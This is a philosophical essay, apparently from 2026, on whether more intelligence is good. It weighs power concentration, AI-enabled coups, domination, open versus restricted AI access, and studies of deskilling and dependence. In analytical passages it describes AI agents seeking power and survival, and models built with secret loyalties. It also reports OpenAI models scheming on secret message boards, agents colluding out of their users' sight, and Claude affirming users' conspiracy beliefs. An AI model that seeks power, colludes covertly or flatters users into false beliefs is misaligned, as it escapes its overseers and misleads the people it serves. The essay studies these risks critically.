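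Philosophers have discussed these questions mostly when writing about improving human minds. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, review the methods and expect them to create difficulties for public policy. Robert Sparrow's *Enhancement and obsolescence* examines the danger of an "enhanced rat race", in which people have to keep improving themselves. For example, parents might buy their daughter the best enhancement available, only for her to find at twenty that younger applicants have a better one. Sparrow doesn't think this objection applies to every enhancement. It depends on how fast the technology improves, whether people can update what they have, how far the benefits are positional and what kind of society they live in.

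A person can be stuck for life with an outdated genetic enhancement, but someone using an AI tool can usually switch to a newer model in a few minutes. Her competitors can switch just as quickly, though. If the tool's only benefit was an advantage over them, she may lose it within a day and still have to pay the subscription.

Someone who thinks understanding is good in itself has a partial answer to this. Even if the extra lessons leave the same 100 applicants with places, 500 people now understand more chemistry, and that is worth something apart from the contest. The answer would fail if understanding had to be rare to be valuable. Hassan notes in *Does Rarity Confer Value?* how often Nietzsche describes great individuals as rare exceptions. If their rarity were part of what made them valuable, making everyone as brilliant as Goethe would destroy what was special about Goethe. It might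 well reduce his fame, but Pythagoras's theorem is no less worth understanding because millions of schoolchildren understand it.

### The least a defender must say

Bostrom and Savulescu's *Human Enhancement Ethics* recommends judging each enhancement by details such as which capacity it improves, who has access, who decides and how it affects other people. A defender of more intelligence could do the same, and often wouldn't need a total. For example, a tutor that teaches a million children to read is good whether or not we can sum their intelligence.

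One general claim avoids most of the disputes about distribution. If the same people exist either way, somebody becomes more intelligent, and nobody else loses intelligence or anything else that matters, then the world is no worse in terms of intelligence. All four rules imply this. Ng's hope for cheap doctors and tutors nearly fits this case, as long as today's doctors and tutors don't lose too much.

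Anyone who wants to go further has to say how much one person's gain is worth compared with another's loss. Suppose we take the equal world and cut 999 people from 10 units to 1. If we simply add up the units, the change is an improvement if the last person ends up with more than 9,001. If we add the square roots instead, she would need about 4.7 million. If only the highest amount counts, 11 would be enough, and if only the lowest counts, no amount would be enough. Anyone who thinks the change could be worthwhile should be able to tell the 999 people roughly how large her gain would have to be.

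## Whether concentrated intelligence becomes power over others

A woman two thousand times as intelligent as her neighbours might invent a vaccine for them, but she might also rule them. If she could rule them, they would have a reason to object to her gain in intelligence, even though none of them had lost any.

### Brilliance and authority

In May 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutton, described a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, much as Legg and Hutter do. The other person replied that this must make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel agreed that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

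If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, its link with power looks weak, since physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because his authority comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. A country can still become powerful through the intelligence of its people. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many inventors like him and acquired an empire. Patel therefore expects AI-run companies to beat their rivals through ordinary business competition, and does not expect a single AI to outwit everyone else.

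Brilliance is not enough to give someone power over others, but it may still matter a good deal. Hardly anyone of very low intelligence becomes a head of government, and a ruler who gained ten IQ points would probably get more of what they wanted. Ambition, charm and a willingness to take risks also matter.

LeCun made a similar point in a social media post, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. He said the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. He thinks people climb hierarchies because they have an urge to dominate, which has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", and he expects developers to build AI without that urge. This is some reassurance about AI itself but very little about the people who control it, since an ambitious person would welcome a brilliant and obedient AI.

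One of Patel's readers drew the opposite conclusion from his argument, that AI is more worrying if power comes from cooperation. A human leader has to persuade, pay or frighten people into working together. An AI can copy itself and pass memories from one copy to another, so a single system with enough computers is already a large organisation. But cooperating with one another doesn't give the copies authority over anyone else. A million copies of a brilliant lawyer could replace the staff of every law firm in a country without gaining a vote in its elections. People can refuse to obey the copies unless they or their owner also controls things like the police and the payroll.

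### What can be proved about seeking power

An AI with no urge to dominate might still seek power because power would help it do something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this we can prove without knowing what the agent wants. He treats power as the range of results, certain or risky, that an agent can bring about. He represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by generating them at random, without favouring any result over another, and assumes that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

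Suppose an agent can go through a left-hand door and choose between tea and coffee, or through a right-hand door and get tea. An agent that prefers coffee goes left. An agent that prefers tea does equally well either way, so it picks a door at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent goes left three times out of four. Tarsney proves more generally that if one path offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. Survival fits this pattern because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

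The result is stronger when extra power improves the agent's chances of getting whatever it might want, as more money or computing power roughly does. Almost every agent will then choose the extra power and accept at least a small loss or risk to get it.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. A travel agency, for example, might pick your holiday at random from four destinations. One voucher lets you strike out a destination, leaving a one in three chance of each of the others. Another lets you raise one destination's chance to one in two, leaving a one in six chance of each of the rest. A man who would enjoy anywhere except Las Vegas should strike it out to be sure of a good holiday. A woman who would enjoy only Venice should raise its chance to one in two. We can't say which voucher gives more power without knowing something about the customer. Tarsney uses a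 case like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about almost any result would do well whatever it wanted, so almost any agent would find such power tempting. Tarsney concludes that his results may predict little about AI agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and stand to lose a lot if they try to seize more power and fail. The results predict much more about an agent with a good chance of controlling everything. Concentration therefore gives a few agents more power and also more reason to seek the rest.

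The proofs also apply to people, so far as people maximise expected utility. They don't show whether developers can give an AI good goals, or goals that include a dislike of power, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept any topping the others suggest, each has absolute power over the pizza. One person's power limits the others' only when people want different things and won't give way.

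### When rulers no longer need people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. If robots can fight and AI systems can run the ministries, someone who wants to seize power no longer needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. A head of state could order military systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. An executive could build a secret loyalty into a model that the armed forces later buy. Or a few people inside a leading developer could have sole access to models that plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone outside can.

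A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. If it needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

AI systems could also refuse, as the special forces did in Moscow. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups, and to check them for hidden loyalties. A model that always did what its owner wanted would be more dangerous here than one with some principles of its own.

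People could also lose their influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, which the paper suggests may matter more, because governments depend on their taxes and work. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and clerks has to keep most of its people educated, healthy and fairly cooperative. If AI companies supply most of its revenue and AI systems staff its security forces, it can neglect everyone else. Elections might still take place, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean.

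Nobody has to intend this. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fear falling behind its rivals. People might get richer at first, through shares or government payments, while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. Later, AI businesses could outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that power might pass to AI systems that no human controls, so preventing any one person from owning everything would not be enough.

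*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. There is some reason to doubt this assumption, because chip factories and power stations need political stability, and voters who were losing their wages could still vote for some time. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion in the meantime, which would make each loss of power harder to reverse.

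In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten their hold on power. A government that gets its revenue from oil has little financial reason to build schools. If AI did most of the work, rich countries might resemble oil states. Parents would still want human teachers, but nobody in power would gain by paying for them.

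Oil states show how much depends on politics. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 from 1995 to 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but doubt that many countries could copy it. They say that fear of revolt leads some autocrats, as in Oman, to build welfare states, and they expect surveillance and armed drones to reduce that fear.

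This is probably too pessimistic about established democracies. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. People whose work had lost its market value might be equally safe as long as their votes still counted. They would be in much more danger if AI also made it easy to manipulate elections or ignore the results.

### Why a kind owner is not enough

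So far the worry has been that powerful people would treat others badly. Suppose instead that one company owns the only superintelligence and its founder is generous. He gives everyone free medicine and an excellent tutor, and never takes them away.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would still call this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard example, a group of slaves whose kindly master mostly leaves them alone. Hardly anyone believes that these slaves have a good deal of freedom, or that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing his master, but both would be true if freedom just meant that nobody interferes with you. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that he hated slavery itself, not "its mere incidents". Pettit's remedy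 is to reduce the master's power over the slaves rather than improve his character.

The founder's customers are far better off than slaves, but they have a similar complaint. A nurse who relies on his system for her job, her son's schooling and her own medicine will hesitate to criticise him in public, even if he has never punished a critic. She has to hope that he stays kind and that his successor is too. Even if the superintelligence ran itself and was perfectly benevolent, she would still live at its discretion.

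Some of this has already happened on a small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes workplaces where an algorithm sets workloads, cuts the hours of workers who miss its targets and can dismiss them, and where workers usually cannot contest its decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether the algorithm dominates the workers or its owners dominate them through it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI companies also hold unaccountable power over their users and can influence elections without answering for it.

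Some critics think Pettit is really talking about security. They see little to complain about if the founder is certain never to interfere. Pettit's followers reply that the nurse is secure only because the founder is good-natured, which she can't control. Other critics say his standard is too broad, because some coalition of your neighbours could always stop you from doing almost anything, which would make domination unavoidable and pointless to complain about. Pettit and Christian List answer that people dominate as a group only if they have organised themselves to act together. Five cloud companies that compete for customers would not count as such a group, but they might if a government could order all of them to cut somebody off.

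Large owners do not always dominate others, either. A single company may supply a city with water, but if the law controls its prices and forbids it to cut off customers for their politics, they do not need to flatter its chairman. In Pettit's view, power stops being arbitrary when the people subject to it control how its holder uses it. This leaves two ways to deal with the founder. Governments could place him under public control, or other people could get superintelligence of their own.

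### The case for giving it to everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defends wide distribution in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Like Sutton, he opposes central control of AI. He argues that no single superintelligence, however carefully designed, could be benevolent to everybody, because people want incompatible things. He thinks safety should come instead from a balance of power like that in a democracy, where people with competing interests check one another.

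If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation. Similarly, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had those skills, people could find and repair the weaknesses first. These are good examples because skill at winning contests is a positional good.

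He adds that progress often comes from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop. He also thinks a developer that keeps its powerful models to itself is more dangerous than one that releases them, because nobody else has the means to check it. His argument fits well with Pettit's, since a person with a capable AI of her own depends less on an owner's kindness.

Zuckerberg admits that the balance could fail if an AI learned to improve itself. He imagines one that gets 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. A company with 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more effective capacity than the other 99% combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies put enough computing power into self-improvement to keep up, but devote most of it to the goals of ordinary people. This would require companies to hold back in a race that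 he describes as perhaps the most competitive in history.

Platformer objects that the essay treats safety as a matter of who has power, when we also need to know whether anyone can control the systems. It points to revelations that OpenAI models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. If agents can cooperate without their users' knowledge, giving everyone an agent doesn't guarantee a billion independent checks. Zuckerberg wants several developers to train models with different values. That would help, but agents with different values could still make deals with each other.

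### The case for holding some abilities back

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that some abilities are too dangerous to give to everyone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he says that killing on a large scale requires both motive and ability, and few people have had both. Someone who can make a deadly virus has usually trained for years and has a career to lose, but AI might give the same ability to a disturbed loner.

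This is close to Persson and Savulescu's worry, and it limits what a balance of power can do. Lawsuits might be fairer if every household had a superintelligent lawyer, but no one would be safer if every household could start a plague, since even a quickly designed vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a serious problem. He wants governments to control the physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments, and he would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Controlling materials is sensible, but waiting for examples is a poor plan for epidemics, because the first epidemic could kill millions of people.

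Restricting access to a model is also easier to reverse than publishing its weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban a dangerous user or fix a flaw, and it can still publish the weights later. Once it does, it can't take them back, and users can often train away the model's refusals.

Developers can restrict AI without limiting good AI to a few people. A company could offer everyone a tutor that knows a lot of biology but won't help design a virus. It could also give a new model to the people who maintain important software some months before anyone else. Zuckerberg accepts a version of this, in which developers share unfinished models with the government so that it can strengthen critical systems before the public release. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much to hold back and for how long.

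The hardest problem for the restrictive side is what to do about the people who keep their access. Davidson and his colleagues count exclusive access among the conditions for a coup, and Amodei himself includes AI companies among those who might abuse their power. If a few companies and agencies have abilities no one else has, outsiders must be able to inspect and overrule them. Restriction also has limits. RAND describes open-weight models and AI agents as already widespread and largely uncontrolled.

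### Access, ownership, direction and the power to refuse

People on both sides talk about who "has" superintelligence, which could mean several different things:

- Access is being able to use a system.
- Ownership is holding the chips or the model's weights, and being able to sell them, rent them out or keep them.
- Direction is deciding what the system tries to do and what it won't do.
- The power to refuse is being able to turn down the system or its owner's terms without ruining your life. It is greater if you can also withhold something the owner needs.

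A bus passenger has access to the bus but doesn't own it or choose the route. If the bus is her only way to get to work, she also can't easily refuse a higher fare.

Zuckerberg's plan is strongest on access. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. He says the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. A mother who can spend $50 on researching her daughter's rare disease will lose to an advertiser who bids $5,000 for the same computing time, even if the research matters far more.

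The auction is also a problem for the superintelligent lawyer. Suppose a tenant using the free lawyer sues her landlord, who buys enough extra computing power to run a thousand copies of his, which check every precedent and rehearse every argument. The contest is unequal even though both sides have a superintelligent lawyer. It would be fair only if extra computing power soon stopped helping, or became so cheap that nobody had to outbid anyone for it.

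Meta would keep ownership of its data centres but give away some of its models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company is publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and plans to publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. This is a real transfer of power, because anyone with suitable hardware could keep running these models even if Meta changed its mind.

The plan also promises users a lot of control over their agents. Each agent would pursue its user's goals and have a private mode that Meta couldn't see into. But Meta would still train the agents and set the legal and safety limits. Its board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, but Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so he could replace directors who opposed him. The limits are also hard to set, because an agent with too few would faithfully serve a user who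 is planning a coup, while too many would mean that Meta, rather than the user, directs the agent.

The plan does least to protect people's power to refuse. A dissatisfied user could switch to a rival company or an open-weight model. But much of a warehouse worker's power over her employer comes from being able to stop work, and a free AI agent on her phone won't restore that power if robots can do her job. Zuckerberg expects AI to create jobs, because computing power will always be limited and will often be better used to invent new things than to replace workers. She keeps her bargaining power if he is right, but otherwise billions of people could have excellent assistants and still have nothing that the owners of the data centres need.

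Restricting access would not help her, because the same companies would keep ownership and control, and she would lose some of her access. Only a serious danger would therefore justify a restriction.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Computing power is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone owns about a quarter of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designs itself. The other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has only three of the sixty largest AI data centres.

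Few newcomers could afford to compete. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. Capital spending by the five companies that own most of the capacity, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the cash their operations bring in. The companies are therefore leasing more of their data centres and bringing in outside investors. This spreads legal ownership but does little to spread control, since a pension fund with a stake in a data centre doesn't decide what runs there.

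The leading developers are in the opposite position. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most of them use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic direct some of the most capable models in the world, but the chip owners could charge them more. This gives each side some power over the other, though it does not directly help anyone else. Epoch AI thinks the top developers may use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, and began tracking this in September with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

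Capable models are much more widely available than chips. Zuckerberg says AI developers copy one another's innovations within months, and he considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable. He also thinks foreign developers have several advantages in open-weight models, because American developers face more restrictions on the data they can use for training.

If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, software companies have that long to use the best models to fix their products before attackers can run similar models without supervision. That delay is useful, but it doesn't restrict access to an ability for long. A short gap also gives ordinary people only limited independence, because they still need expensive chips to run a large model and depend on a company choosing to publish it.

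### Evidence that would favour each answer

Zuckerberg's case would be stronger if software became harder to break into as capable open-weight models spread, which would suggest that defenders gain more from these models than attackers do. It would also be stronger if the models ran nearly as well on a cheap laptop, since people could then use them without renting computing power. Exclusive access would look more dangerous if developers began to keep their best models for themselves and their lead kept growing.

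Amodei's case depends on whether AI lets ordinary people do serious harm they otherwise could not. Researchers could test this fairly safely by giving untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a virus, and comparing those who have a model's help with those who have only the internet. A large difference would be a good reason to withhold that ability, even if open models had made software safer. The case for restriction would also be stronger if independent inspectors could see how companies use the models they hold back and publish what they find.

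These tests could easily favour wide access in law and software and restriction in parts of biology, but they would not measure whether governments still needed their citizens. For that, Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If other governments came to rely as heavily on taxes from AI companies, they would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could read, work or stay healthy.

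## Whether people become dependent on intelligence they do not control

A woman who can no longer do her job without an AI company's system has lost most of her power to refuse the company's terms. She is dependent on the system, meaning she relies on a capacity she does not control and could not easily replace.

### Losing a skill and relying on a supplier

People can become dependent either by losing a skill because they stop using it or by coming to rely on a supplier who is free to withdraw the service, raise its price or change how it works.

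People can lose a skill to AI without becoming dependent on the company that supplies it, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a translator runs an open-weight model on her own laptop and slowly forgets her French. Nobody can take the model away from her. Her colleague still translates every page himself, but all his publishers require him to submit his work through one company's AI checker, and that company could double its fee at any time. The two problems need different remedies, such as practising French for her and a better contract for him.

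Losing a skill and depending on a supplier are worse together. A hospital whose doctors can still read scans may be able to bargain when the supplier of its AI system raises the price, but if the doctors have forgotten how, it has to pay.

Losing a skill does not always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The paper doesn't count this as a loss of power, because these people can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Losing the ability to tell whether somebody was lying to them would be different.

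### Experiments on learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and skill. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment was a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Over four 90-minute maths sessions, some pupils practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had no AI.

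KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Pupils with the tutor version, which gave hints, solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as pupils without AI. The hints prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the test. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they may not have seen a reason to use it differently.

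Adults who already have a profession can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. One group could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. This difference is fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily have been chance.

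The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and probably learned by fixing them. This is a problem for anyone who expects people to supervise AI, since a supervisor mainly needs to notice when the code is wrong.

Some of the programmers with AI still learned a lot. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, while four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. Two let it write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so perhaps the curious ones would have done well anyway.

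*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments with a newer model. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised trials. In the first, people worked through a dozen fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three. On those three problems, people who had started with AI gave the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. But the rule for excluding people who couldn't do fractions had removed more of them from the group without AI, which made the gap look bigger. When the researchers corrected this in a second trial, the scores were 71% for the group that had started with AI and 77% for the other group. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, they were 76% and 89%.

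People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so it is more likely that those without AI had warmed up and that the others found the work tedious after getting instant answers. In the first and third trials, people who had had access to AI also skipped more of the final problems. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

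### Doctors before and after AI

These experiments show that people learn or practise less when AI gives them the answers, but they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence of experts losing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, examined four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a fall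 of 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

This study was not randomised, so the later patients may have been healthier in ways the researchers did not measure, or the doctors may have been busier that winter. Scimex notes that the researchers stressed this limit. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. So the Polish result is a good reason to keep testing doctors without AI, but weak evidence about what years of use would do.

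*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) is an observational study of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested more AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had reached the teams of two elite contests. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise harder while others use it to avoid practising. But losing interest in programming might also have led some people to use more AI and improve less.

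### Judgement

A person can keep all her skills and still let a machine decide what she believes or whom she should leave. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt the AI's moral judgements or act against their own values. Another AI model rated the conversations, and its ratings were usually close to those of human raters.

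Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that this would still be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. In some conversations, Claude told users that they were right about a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote users' messages to a romantic partner word for word, and a few people who had sent such messages later regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me".

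About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm of this kind, compared with under 1% for software development. Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

The study can't show whether anyone's judgement declined, because it looked at single conversations instead of following people over time. Someone who asks an AI whether to forgive her sister may ignore the answer, or may already have relied on horoscopes for such decisions. The results do show that some people let an AI make decisions that depend on their own values, which is more serious than losing a skill such as navigation.

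### How shared knowledge could erode

Even if AI improves everyone's decisions today, people might collectively end up knowing less. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of her own case, such as when she will need the money. Knowing her own case is useless if she doesn't know what a bond is. When she studies, she learns about both, and a little of what she learns adds to what everyone knows. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a rare bug may post the solution online. But the investor studies for her own benefit, so she doesn't consider how her learning helps others.

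AI then gives her good advice about her own case. She has less reason to study, so she adds less to the common stock. Meanwhile the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the result with an equation, which we can simplify to:

next year's knowledge = 1 / (*C* + 1 / (*K* + *N*))

*K* is how precisely people understand the general facts now, *N* is what this year's learning adds, and *C* is how much the world changes. Suppose *K* is 1, *N* is 1 and *C* is 0.5. Next year's knowledge is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5), which is still 1, so learning just keeps up with change. If AI halves the amount people add, next year's knowledge is 1 / (0.5 + 0.67), or about 0.86.

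In the model, people study less as knowledge falls, because studying your own case is less useful when you understand less about the subject in general. Knowledge then falls further, instead of settling at about 0.78 as it would if people went on adding 0.5 a year. It can eventually reach zero, and then even excellent personal advice doesn't help because nobody understands enough to use it.

This collapse happens only if people are very sensitive to the rewards of learning. Near zero, a 10% cut in the reward would have to make them study at least a third less. If they are less sensitive, some knowledge survives. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, gives professions with compulsory training as a case where AI would erode shared knowledge without destroying it. Medical students have to learn anatomy whether or not they expect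 to need it.

The basic version of the model also assumes that AI discovers no general knowledge itself, which seems less reasonable now that AI systems have begun proving theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that adds knowledge, and find that some knowledge then always survives, though people may still end up with less than before. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and gives everyone the same preferences. This objection is fair, because old people teach young ones and some people study a subject all their lives for no reward.

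There are some signs of this mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, because people were asking AI instead. But fewer questions online could mean less new knowledge or just fewer repeats of old questions.

As a remedy, they suggest that governments limit how accurate AI advice can be, after a temporary ban if knowledge has already fallen too far. This is hard to accept, because a doctor would have to give a patient worse advice than she could have so that other people would keep studying. They also suggest better ways of sharing what people learn, which helps everyone in the model without requiring anyone to accept worse advice. But it may matter who does the sharing. In a related model, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised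 local systems with a single global one makes people learn less about at least one thing.

### Plato on writing

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an early version of this worry. Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth invented writing and offered it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that it would make people forgetful, because they would rely on marks outside themselves. They would read a great deal without being taught and seem wise when they weren't. Socrates adds that a written text can only repeat itself when questioned.

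Thamus was partly right that writing weakens memory. In 1935 Avdo Međedović, a singer from Montenegro who could not read, dictated a song of more than 12,000 lines to visiting scholars. Very few people who can read could do anything like it. But Thamus's complaint itself survives only because Plato wrote it down. Writing also gave us geometry textbooks and medical records, and hardly anyone would give those up to get the singers back.

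This history is good evidence that losing a skill is not always a disaster. It is less reassuring about AI, because someone reading a book still has to do most of the thinking. A student with a geometry book must follow the proof herself, but with a chatbot she can ask for the answer and copy it. The chatbot can also change after she starts using it, unlike a book she has bought.

### When a rented tool is one's own

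In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while another person, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers thought the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

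If "The Extended Mind" is right, testing a doctor without her AI may be as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook. The Polish doctors would then have found fewer growths because the researchers had taken away part of what the doctors now think with, not because the doctors had become worse at finding them.

But not every tool qualifies. Clark and Chalmers required that Otto always have the notebook with him, be able to use it easily and trust what it says without checking. They also suggested that he must have accepted each entry at some point. A pupil who copies an answer she has never thought about fails this last condition, and so do most people who ask an AI something new. An assistant that stores a lawyer's own notes on her cases would come much closer to meeting it.

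Suppose that Otto rents his notebook from a company. One night the company replaces the museum's address with that of a gallery that has paid for visitors. Otto trusts the notebook and goes to the gallery. If the notebook is part of his mind, the company has tampered with his memory, which is far worse than selling him a faulty product. The extended mind argument therefore gives less reason to worry about people relying on tools, but more reason to worry about somebody else controlling them.

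A tool can really be yours even if you could lose it. A stroke could take Inga's memory, and thieves can steal notebooks. A rented tool is different because its owner can change or remove it at will. Tenants have a similar problem, but a rented flat can still be a home if the law stops the landlord from changing the locks or doubling the rent overnight.

A rented AI could count as the user's own on similar terms. Its supplier would have to give notice before changing or withdrawing it, and let users take their stored notes to a competitor. The AI would also have to act for the user even when the supplier would profit from something else. An open-weight model on a user's own computer already meets most of these conditions, though the user may not know what its developer trained it to favour. Even with all these protections, users could forget how to do the work themselves.

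### When the total rises and people decline

Suppose we could add up intelligence after all, and that machines go from 100 units to 300 while people go from 100 to 60. The total rises from 200 to 360, but 40 units of the machines' 240-unit lead come from our decline. Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* that machines may surpass us sooner than expected if we keep degrading human intelligence.

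Whether someone who thinks intelligence is good in itself would welcome the change depends on why they think so. Under Hurka's early theory, which is about human nature, the people's 40 units are a loss and the machines' gain has no value. A perfectionist who values understanding wherever it occurs could call the change an improvement if the machines use their capacity and really understand something.

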